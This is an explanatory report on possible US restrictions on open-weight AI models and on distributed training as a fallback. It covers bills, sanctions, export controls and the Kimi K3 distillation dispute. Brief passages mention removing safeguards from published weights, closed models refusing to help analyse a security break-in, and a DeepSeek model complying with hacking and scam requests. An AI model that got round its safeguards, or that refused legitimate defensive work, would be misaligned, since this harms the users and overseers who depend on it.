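# Restrictions on open-weight AI releases, and distributed training as a fallback

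## What an open-weight release is and where it can be stopped

An open-weight release is the publication of a trained AI model as files that anyone can download and run. Developers in China, the United States and Europe release language models this way, and businesses and researchers adapt them and build products on them. During 2026, US legislators and officials have considered bills, export controls and rules for the largest developers that could make such releases rarer or end them. Some supporters of open models argue that people could still train new ones from scratch on computers scattered across the internet.

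### The terms, with one model as the example

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2026. It consists of an architecture, which is the design of the calculation, and weights, which are 1.6 trillion learned numbers. It is an open-weight model because DeepSeek put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, stays on the servers of its developer or a partner, and users send it requests over the internet.

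Training from scratch starts with random weights. The chips process a batch of text, adjust the weights slightly to fit it better, share the adjustment with one another, and repeat this billions of times, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). This produced a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet follow instructions reliably.

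Fine-tuning is further training of existing weights for a narrower purpose. DeepSeek fine-tuned its base model into several specialists, including one for mathematics and one for coding. It trained them first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards good answers. Finally, it trained a single model to match the specialists' outputs. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. DeepSeek distilled its own models here, but the practice becomes contentious when a developer distills a competitor's closed model without permission.

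Adapting existing weights is much more common than training from scratch. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, made its current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by applying large-scale reinforcement learning to the earlier Kimi K3 (问舟, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, 2026). Developers have built more than 170,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to a news report on Hugging Face's autumn review (凤凰网, *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月*, 2026). All of these derivatives depend on base models that someone else paid to train. If new base models stopped appearing, this work could continue for years, but only on the old ones.

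An open-weight release also provides less than an open-source one. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include the training data and code, so that others can replicate the model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none provided the data recipe that the standard open-source definition requires. In most cases, then, outsiders can run and modify a published model but cannot repeat its training run, so a group training from scratch has to assemble its own data.

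### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The usual estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an individual weight) for each token. Making a prediction takes about two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to correct the weights takes about four.

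DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs one refinement, because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, the experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Some 49 billion of the 1.6 trillion parameters are active for any one token, and only the active ones belong in the formula:

6 × (49 × 10^9) × (33 × 10^12) ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 operations

Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give a training compute estimate of 3.2 × 10^26 operations, about 33 times too high. Coverage under state frontier AI laws depends on training compute, so an error that large could wrongly place a developer above a threshold.

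The same arithmetic works for INTELLECT-1, a model from the company Prime Intellect that was trained over the internet. It has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which comes to 6 × 10^22 operations. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the same figure. DeepSeek's run used about 160 times as many operations.

The estimate is rough. It omits fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which may be substantial for a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. Nobody can make the estimate unless the developer discloses the number of tokens or someone infers it.

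### From training to sale

An open-weight model passes through six steps between the developer's data centre and a paying customer. Different people control these steps, and a law or order usually binds only some of them.

| Link | Who acts | What a measure here could stop | What it could leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | New models, open or closed | Every model that already exists |
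| Publication | The developer | The first upload of the weights | A closed service running the same model |
| Hosting | Websites that store the files | Distribution through those sites | Other sites, and direct copying |
| Download | Anyone who copies the files | New copies within one country | Copies already on disk, and users abroad |
| Use | Anyone who runs the model | Lawful use by the people it covers | Publication, and everyone else's use |
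| Sale | Companies selling access or products | Commercial services | Research and private use |

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an example of how far apart these links can be. When Moonshot launched the model on 23 October, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had removed hacking material from the training data. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. Customers could therefore use the model for twelve days before its weights were public, and a ban on publishing weights would not by itself have affected that service.

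Hosting and download come next. Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page for the model, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, offers the files and a few lines of code that download them and start a server. Few people have a machine that could run that server, because the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. Compressing them to half a byte each still leaves 1.4 terabytes, which 问舟 judged basically out of reach for a single consumer machine.

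Most users of a model this large therefore depend on a company with servers to run it. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) lists Amazon and Microsoft among the firms that can offer openly published models, along with specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. Hosting by other companies also helps developers. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand exceeded its computing capacity. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) points out that publishing the weights could spread the model far beyond the company's own machines. So an order forbidding American cloud companies to serve such a model would cut off most of its American users, even if downloading the files stayed legal. It would matter much less for a small model that fits on a laptop.

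Developers already set their own conditions on selling access to open-weight models. Lambert notes that the licences of Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open let anyone download the weights, but require a separate agreement from companies that sell access to the model and pass a $20 million threshold. Courts have tested few of these terms.

A headline such as "ban on open models" could refer to a rule at any of the six links. The text of the measure determines which link the rule applies to and whom it binds.

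### Why nobody can recall published weights

A developer can withdraw a closed model by switching off the service, but can't withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because each downloaded copy is complete and runs without contacting the developer. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* lists this as one of the advantages, because a business can keep one version indefinitely, fine-tune it, and run it on a machine with no internet connection.

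Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) opposes prohibition but grants that released weights are "beyond the original developer’s control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed it by early August, including Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI. A contributor to Tech Policy Press, who wants the federal government's risk review of closed models to cover open ones as well, acknowledges that users can sometimes remove a model's guardrails in minutes.

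Some developers use licences to reserve the right to recall a model after release. According to Lambert, Google's terms for its early Gemma models allow it to restrict use remotely. Google has little more than this contractual right to stop someone from using a copy on a disconnected computer.

A ban on publication can thus stop only future releases. If one took effect tomorrow, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain on thousands of disks. A government could still order websites to delete the files or forbid companies to use them, which might be enough to stop businesses with lawyers and auditors from using the models. Copies would survive, but the models would slowly fall behind newer closed ones.

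### Who publishes the strongest open-weight models

Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score of any open-weight model on a composite index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with 337 points against 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each model's lag by how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the same level. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

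These figures grow between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and the other 29 days have passed since then. Averages vary less. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the typical lag since January 2026 at four months.

The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity, where the top open model is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Perhaps developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to the questions they can see, in which case the shorter estimates understate the lag somewhat. All of these comparisons also leave out any closed models that laboratories have built but not released.

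Strong models occasionally come with more than weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes its model as open source and reports that the largest version ranked first or second among open-weight models on most coding and agent benchmarks at its release. It did worse on expert-level science.

The case for a fallback depends more on the gap between one open model and the next than on the gap to the closed frontier. If Kimi K3.1 Pro and its Chinese rivals disappeared but Ergo stayed, users of open models would lose about three months of progress by Raschka's measure. A distributed run would then be worthwhile only if it could produce a better model than Ergo.

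### The claim and its four checks

The claim is that if governments curtail open-weight releases, distributed training from scratch becomes the only open route to new models. Distributed training means training one model on machines in separate places, often with separate owners, over ordinary internet connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this community training from that of large companies, which also split training runs between their own data centres. Only community training could serve as a fallback for people without a data centre.

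The claim that distributed training is the only route left could be wrong because another route may stay open or because distributed training may turn out to be unusable. Four checks cover both possibilities and can be applied in order to any proposed measure.

1. Does the measure stop releases? The claim needs a yes. A rule about government purchasing or commercial hosting may leave publication untouched, and a rule for one group of developers leaves the rest free to publish. In the dispute that followed Kimi K3, for instance, Anthropic favoured action against distillation by Chinese companies and opposed a blanket ban on open weights.

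2. Does another source remain? The claim needs a no. Under the policy that Anthropic seems to want, Just Security expects that US authorities would still approve models from Mistral, Nvidia, Google and others. If Congress restrained American developers instead, foreign models would still be available, as Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* observes. Public bodies are a further possibility: a Swiss consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code, Mozilla reports. Permission to publish does not guarantee publication, however. The Manhattan Institute describes American open releases as voluntary one-offs around which nobody can plan.

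3. Can distributed training produce a comparable model? The claim needs a yes, and "comparable" has to mean comparable with the best open model still available. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms*, from a company that trains models this way, maintains that no core technical obstacle stands in the way. Epoch AI agreed in late 2025 that runs at frontier scale were technically feasible, but thought it unlikely that such projects would gather enough computing power this decade.

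4. Would the distributed run itself be lawful? The claim needs a yes here too, at least for anyone who wants to build a business on the result. Large data centres are easy for regulators to find, and scattered machines are not, so a distributed run might escape enforcement. That would not make it legal. A rule against publishing weights above a certain capability, for example, would apply to the finished model wherever the training took place.

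## Checking measures aimed at Chinese models

In early December 2026, no federal law barred a private person or company in the United States from downloading a Chinese open-weight model. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story from mid-November, noted that US officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. Members of Congress have proposed bills that would do so, and the president could use existing powers to act without a new law. Few of these measures would apply to downloading a model.

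### The bills in Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

| Bill | What it would forbid | Who would have to obey | Penalty | Derivative models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's decoupling bill (S. 321) | Importing AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China, and exporting such things to China | Any importer or exporter | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for wilful breaches; civil fines for others | No express rule | Introduced January 2025; sent to the Senate Judiciary Committee |
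| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal purchase or use of AI models on a government list | Federal agencies | None for private users | Would depend on how officials draw up the list | Introduced June 2025 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Exports to, and dealings with, foreign companies that the government penalises for distilling closed US models | US companies and individuals | Existing penalties for breaking export controls and sanctions | No express rule | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in April 2026 |
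| BLADE Act (S. 5252) | The same, with less discretion for the government | US companies and individuals | The same | No express rule | Introduced August 2026; sent to the Senate Banking Committee |
| September 2026 bill promoting US open models | No reported ban | Nobody outside government | None reported | Not relevant | Advancing in September 2026 |

Republican U.S. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the broadest of these bills, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*. It would ban imports of AI "technology or intellectual property" developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. Model weights would almost certainly count, since the definition covers anything that could contribute to AI capabilities. The ban would also cover much else, because the examples of technology include memory, hard drives and cloud services made to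 run AI, and the definition of AI includes any software that uses computation to help make decisions. The Commerce Department would have 90 days to write regulations to implement the ban.

It is less clear who the importer of a model would be. The bill takes its definition of "export" from existing export-control law but does not define "importation". When Moonshot uploads a model to Hugging Face, an American company, the file has arguably entered the country before any American user downloads it. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* that the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country, has no power over purely digital transmissions. But Hawley's bill is worded more broadly than the statute in that case, so a court might well apply it to downloads.

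Other parts of the bill would stop Americans from doing AI research and development with Chinese companies and universities. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the bill as proposed but not enacted.

The No Adversarial AI Act covers only the government's own use of AI, so private companies could keep using DeepSeek even if federal agencies had to give it up. John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the chair and the senior Democrat of the House's China committee, introduced it at a hearing, MeriTalk reported. The government would publish a list of AI models developed by foreign adversaries and update it every 180 days, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). An agency could buy or use a listed model, for research for example, only if its head approved and notified Congress and the White House budget office in writing. Agencies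 do use Chinese models. A government website had deployed one from Alibaba to help people search proposed regulations, according to the November Reuters story.

Two further bills would punish foreign developers for distilling American models. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* began in the U.S. House of Representatives in April 2026. In August, four senators from both parties introduced a similar bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. Both target the "model extraction attack", which means taking a model's capabilities without permission in order to build or improve another model. The developer must also have bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broken terms of service that forbid training on the outputs. Officials may infer the developer's purpose from circumstances such as the volume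 of queries or how their timing fits the development of another model. The bills cover only the extraction of closed models with American owners, so distilling an open-weight model like Amazon's Ergo would not qualify.

Under both bills, officials would have 180 days to identify offenders and 210 days to decide on or make the first Entity List additions. The bills differ in how much choice they give the government. In the House bill as introduced, an interagency committee would vote on whether to put an offender on the Entity List, and the president could decide whether to impose sanctions. Under the BLADE Act, Commerce would have to list every offender and any subsidiary of which it owns at least half, and the president would have to block the offender's property unless a waiver served the national interest. The House bill may also have moved toward mandatory penalties since April. The Congressional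 Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) describes the version that the House committee approved, under which offenders "would be subject to export controls and sanctions".

Neither text has a clause on downloading models. An American company that used a sanctioned developer's model would have to stop paying the developer and could not sign contracts with it. The Congressional Budget Office expected the House bill to affect only a small number of people and companies and to cost them well below $214 million a year in total. That estimate would make little sense if the bill forced every American user to give up Qwen or Kimi.

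The definitions reach past China in one respect, because they cover any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack. A European developer that trained on OpenAI's outputs in breach of its terms could therefore end up on the Entity List, but an American developer that did the same could not. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the House bill's aim but asks Congress to narrow it so that it does not discourage legitimate research. The House committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none, according to the tracking site The Lobby. The BLADE Act has not had a comparable vote. The U.S. Senate record shows that it was referred to the Banking Committee on 5 August.

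The bill that advanced in September is gentler. It would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Derivative models

Much of the practical effect of any ban would depend on how it treats derivative models. For example, Anysphere, the American company behind the coding tool Cursor, built Composer 2 on a version of Kimi. Under Hawley's bill, a prosecutor could argue that Anysphere imported Chinese technology when it obtained the Kimi weights. The company could reply that it developed Composer 2 in the United States, and Cursor's customers could reply that they had imported nothing. Sections 2 and 3 of the bill, which contain the definitions and the import ban, do not resolve this dispute.

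The distillation bills would not affect Composer 2 unless Moonshot is sanctioned. Even then, the effect on Anysphere would depend on whether Moonshot kept a legal interest in the modified weights, for example through its licence.

Legislators could close the gap by extending a ban to derivatives. Even a narrow clause covering fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions would reach many of the 170,000 models that developers have built on Qwen. A wider clause could include any model trained on a Chinese model's outputs. An American developer who trained a base model from scratch, but used some text generated by Qwen, might then be breaking the law without knowing it. Inspectors would struggle to prove such a case, because they cannot reliably identify the source of each piece of training text from the finished weights.

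The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) in the House and section 1651 of the Senate's version of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 are also worth checking for such a clause. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so members often attach proposals to it that would stall on their own. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had only been approved in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Congress was still negotiating the bill in early December, so section 1651 could change or be dropped before the president signs a final version.

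### What an Entity List entry forbids

The executive branch could act without waiting for Congress. During 2025 it considered adding several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List, issuing a security advisory, making American hosts liable for breaches and writing new supply-chain rules, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*. Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked all four ideas. In July 2026 several of them came back, along with sanctions.

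The Commerce Department requires a licence for exports to foreign parties on its Entity List. If Moonshot were listed, an American company would need a licence before sending it any chips, software or technical data that US export rules cover. Downloading Kimi brings weights in from Moonshot and sends it none of these things, so the licence requirement would not apply. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls imposing export controls on imports a "puzzling idea".

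Axios nevertheless reported that a listing would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". The rule would not do this, though cautious corporate lawyers might advise companies to act as if it did.

The Commerce Department put Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, on the Entity List in January 2025. The listing has not stopped Zhipu from publishing models or Americans from downloading them, and some American businesses still use them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, reports that the American coding platforms Cursor and Windsurf have integrated Zhipu's models. In July 2026, Hugging Face ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own servers to analyse a break-in by OpenAI's agents. Zhipu has also published the newer GLM-5.3.

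A listing could still affect a developer. It makes American chips and software harder to buy, and it could complicate partnerships in which a US host sends technical information back to the developer. These effects might reduce the number or quality of later releases, though Zhipu's record suggests that they can take a long time to appear.

### Sanctions, supply-chain rules and pressure

Sanctions go further than the Entity List because they cover payments and contracts as well as exports. The president can impose them under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which the BLADE Act also relies on. If Moonshot were sanctioned, an American company could not pay it for access to its servers or sign a licence agreement with it.

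Sanctions that banned agreements with Chinese developers could be enough to remove many hosts for the largest models. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If sanctions made that agreement illegal, Amazon or Microsoft could not offer Kimi K3 without breaching the licence, even if no rule mentioned hosting. A model with a licence that didn't require such an agreement would avoid this problem.

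A free download is a harder case because IEEPA does not let the president restrict imports of "information or informational materials", a limit known as the Berman amendment. Two federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok. It is unsettled whether model weights are informational materials. A user would argue that published numbers are information like any other, and the government would probably reply that weights are a working product.

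Supply-chain rules could restrict hosting directly. Commerce's Information and Communications Technology and Services (ICTS) programme lets it prohibit transactions in foreign technology that endangers national security. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* suggests using the programme to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending users' requests to servers in China, and gives two precedents. In June 2024 Commerce banned the products of the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky, because Russian law could compel it to help the intelligence services. In January 2025 it banned a whole category of connected-vehicle technology from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. Commerce could follow the first precedent to write a rule about Moonshot alone, or the second to cover Chinese models in general. Because the programme rests on IEEPA, a challenger could raise the Berman amendment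 here too.

The other options rely on making companies cautious. One idea from 2025 was an executive order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. No host can honestly give such a guarantee for a model of this size, so large companies would probably drop the models. Advisories are easier to issue but aren't binding. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House cyber office considered one in 2025. In September 2026, the NSA issued a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and congressional investigators later used it.

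The newest proposal is to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed the idea, according to the Reuters story. Its sources said the aim was to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support.

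### The Kimi K3 episode

Most of these ideas came up for discussion again within a few weeks of Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models, which made it an attractive replacement for them.

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through distillation. He also said the company had obtained advanced chips directly and through computing clusters in Thailand. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for "covert, industrial-scale distillation attacks". Neither man objected to distillation as such, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* quotes Kratsios defending "legitimate AI distillation" that makes smaller and more efficient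 models.

Moonshot denied the charge and credited its own innovations. Nathan Lambert, who tracks open models, also doubted it, because Fable 5 had appeared too late to be useful for distillation. Anthropic had launched that model for general use on 9 June, five weeks before Kimi K3. Moonshot could have trained on earlier Claude models, but officials had named Fable. Timing would matter a great deal under the BLADE Act, because officials could infer distillation partly from the timeline.

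Evidence about Kimi K3's danger was also mixed. The American and British government testing institutes jointly evaluated its hacking abilities and found them significantly below those of other frontier models.

White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spent weeks discussing options including sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* gives this account, based on New York Times interviews with officials and industry figures. A ban had become more likely than in 2025 because Sriram Krishnan, an important adviser in the earlier debates, had left and national security hawks had gained influence.

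The industry's main reply became *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter Microsoft published on 24 July. Microsoft and its co-signatories argued that open models let businesses avoid depending on a single supplier and give defenders tools comparable to those of attackers. They asked officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with unlawful extraction, and proposed "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to address unlawful extraction. The letter does not mention China, although Chinese models had prompted the dispute.

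The signatories and their opponents both had money at stake in the dispute, which Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry". Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, while OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from closed ones. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* reported that both laboratories were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did not sign. OpenAI did, although The Decoder reported that it was pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals at the time. DoorDash signed while House committees were investigating its use of Kimi. Prime Intellect, which trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet, also signed.

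Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July. The US government could then limit what Americans did with the model but could no longer keep it from spreading.

The administration soon retreated and turned to making American models more competitive. Its new framework for reviewing powerful models before release is voluntary and covers closed models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the framework includes an explicit statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after release. Industry officials expected no hard measures before Chinese leader Xi Jinping's visit in September.

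Pressure for restrictions continued in Congress. In late July, Senator Tom Cotton urged Lutnick to tighten export controls and set broader limits on government contractors' use of Chinese models, according to IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*. The retreat depended on a lobbying campaign and a diplomatic visit, so it may not last.

### The case for restriction and the replies

On 20 November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report making the most detailed case for restriction. Their investigators spent seven months on it and questioned Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, and DoorDash routes some internal tasks through Kimi.

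The two chairmen compare Chinese models with the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE. Congress was warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

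This comparison is good on how hard it is to switch models but weaker on control. Replacing a model that runs throughout a company's software could take months of work. But if the developer disappeared or turned hostile, the company would keep the weights it already has and could lose only better versions. The committees argue that Beijing wants this kind of dependence and point to state subsidies, below-cost prices and licences that now require large commercial users to negotiate.

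The chairmen begin their security argument with Zhipu. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's latest model could build complete cyber exploits by itself, about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anyone can remove the safeguards from the published weights with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairmen also describe breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

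These cases are good evidence that strong open-weight models help attackers, but poor evidence for an American ban on using the models. A rule on downloads will not deter a criminal who breaks into a bank, and American rules would not bind an attacker in another country. The argument for a ban is stronger for defenders' own systems. If a Chinese model has hidden weaknesses, keeping it out of power grids and defence contracts reduces the damage those weaknesses could do.

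The committees' recommendations follow this narrower logic, and none of the headings they are grouped under calls for a general ban. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) counts twelve recommendations. They include a bar on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and sensitive critical infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials" listing the models inside a product. They also include an American open-weight programme, because the committees found that the United States had no competitive open alternative at the price customers wanted. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), which announced the report, presented the existing choice as one between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap Chinese ones.

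Supporters of open models reply that restrictions could weaken American defences. Their best example is the July break-in at Hugging Face. Closed American models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards classified the request as hacking, so the company used Zhipu's GLM 5.2, which a rule against Chinese models would have prevented. But an American open-weight model of similar ability could also have done the analysis, so the example supports keeping strong open models available more than keeping Chinese ones.

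Another proposal, from *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, is to give every capable model the same safety tests for hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, and to allow only models that pass onto the US market. China already requires developers, foreign or domestic, to pass its review before offering a model to the public. To address copying, Just Security recommends that companies complain to the International Trade Commission, which can order infringing imports out of the market. This remedy is doubtful for downloaded models because the commission lacks power over digital transmissions.

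*Test, Standardize, Restrict* also recommends starting with tests, but predicts that they will lead to restrictions. It cites a government evaluation in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused almost all of them. It also cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write severely insecure code when a prompt mentioned topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. It estimates that regular testing would cost about $60 million a year.

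Its proposed standard would also measure ideological alignment with a foreign adversary, and its author thinks no current Chinese model would come close to passing. A test applied to all models could therefore have the same effect as a ban on Chinese ones. The results would depend largely on what the test measured, and open-weight models from any country would do badly if it penalized safeguards that users can remove.

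### Could the government enforce a download ban?

A ban on downloads could be aimed at the websites, the companies that run the models or the people who download them. Websites would be the easiest place to start. Hugging Face, an American company, would have to remove the files if it received a valid order. Congress took a similar approach to TikTok in 2024, with a law that made app stores and hosting companies liable to fines but did not penalise users.

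If one site removed the files, users could still download them from Alibaba's own model-sharing site in China or copy them from each other. To block foreign sources, the government would have to make internet providers filter traffic, and a VPN connection through another country would get around most filters.

Restrictions on Chinese models are easier to enforce when the models are large. Most users of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro depend on a hosting company, which a government can find and penalize. Airbnb told Reuters that the Chinese models it uses run only through approved US-based providers, so an order to those providers would cut off its access without anyone inspecting Airbnb. An order to OpenRouter, a marketplace through which users reach many models, would also have a large effect, since the three most popular models there in October were Chinese. A small Qwen model running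 on a laptop would be almost impossible to detect.

Companies that run models on their own servers fall somewhere in between. Large ones have auditors, contracts and employees who might report a breach, and most would comply. Checking the others would take effort. The House committees took seven months, using document requests and briefings, to examine three companies that had cooperated at least in part. A bill of materials would help only if companies filled it in honestly and knew which models they were using, which they may not if a supplier has renamed a derivative several times.

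Prosecuting individuals would be slow and legally uncertain. The criminal penalties in Hawley's bill apply only to wilful violations, so a prosecutor would have to show that a user knew the conduct was unlawful. A ban under IEEPA would be open to challenge under the Berman amendment, and researchers who regard published weights as speech or information could challenge either measure under the First Amendment.

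A download ban would probably remove the largest Chinese models from most American products, because hosting companies and corporate lawyers would enforce it in practice. It would have little effect on hobbyists, criminals, small models or copies already downloaded. A ban on commercial hosting would achieve most of the same result with fewer legal difficulties, so it is the more likely choice if the US government changes its policy again.

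### Which measures would end access

Hawley's import ban comes closest to ending lawful access, if courts or regulators apply it to downloads. A broad ICTS rule could end lawful access for businesses if it covered use as well as hosting. If it covered only hosting, Americans would lose practical access to the largest models but keep the small ones. Sanctions on Moonshot could have a similar effect on Kimi, because large hosts could no longer sign the agreement its licence requires.

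The No Adversarial AI Act and the proposed limits on contractors and critical infrastructure would shrink the market for Chinese models. Host liability, advisories and disclosure would do the same, as would the two distillation bills if officials used them against a leading developer. Companies might abandon Chinese models, and developers would have less reason to serve American customers, but a researcher could still download the weights.

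An Entity List entry alone does little of either. Zhipu is on the list, and its models are still used in the United States. The September bill and the voluntary White House framework don't change access either.

None of these measures would prohibit Chinese developers from publishing models, so people outside the United States could keep downloading new ones. The answer to the first of the four checks is therefore no outside the United States. Inside the country, it would be a qualified yes only under Hawley's bill or a broad rule on use, and neither was in force in December 2026.

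## Checking whether export controls reach published weights

None of the measures aimed at Chinese developers would stop an American company from publishing a model. Export controls might, because uploading a file to a public website makes it available in every country at once. So far the government has not used them that way. US export rules exempt published technology, and the only control officials have written specifically for model weights covered closed models. In June 2026, however, a Commerce Department letter led one company to take two closed models offline worldwide. An American lab planning an open release now has to consider whether it could receive a similar letter before it publishes the weights.

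### How the rules decide whether an export needs a licence

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An exporter has to check whether the regulations cover an item, whether the item is on a control list, and who will receive it and for what purpose.

The regulations cover goods, software and technology that are in the United States or originate there, plus some foreign products made with American technology. "Technology" means information for developing, producing or using something, so a design file can need a licence, as a machine can. Section 734.7 excludes published technology and software, meaning items the public can get without restrictions on passing them on. Posting an item on an open website is enough. Nearly all the later checks apply only to items the regulations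 cover, so an exporter of published material can usually stop here.

The exclusion for published material has exceptions. Some encryption software stays under export controls after publication unless the publisher meets extra conditions. Certain files for 3D-printing guns also stay controlled. The Commerce Department created both exceptions by regulation and could write another for model weights.

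If the regulations cover an item, the exporter looks for it on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. In 4E091, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. The entry and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence.

An item that is not on the list usually needs no licence, but it may need one for a particular recipient or use, such as a company on the Entity List or a foreign military-intelligence agency. BIS can also send a company an "is-informed" letter saying that a given export now requires a licence. The letter can be confidential, and it binds only the company that receives it.

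Under US export regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. The term "foreign person" excludes US citizens and permanent residents but includes people on temporary visas, so giving controlled weights to a Canadian engineer on a temporary visa in California could require a licence for Canada.

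### The 2025 control on closed models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its first control on model weights on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Its *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) dealt mostly with chips, but it also created ECCN 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* notes that the count included later training as well as the initial run.

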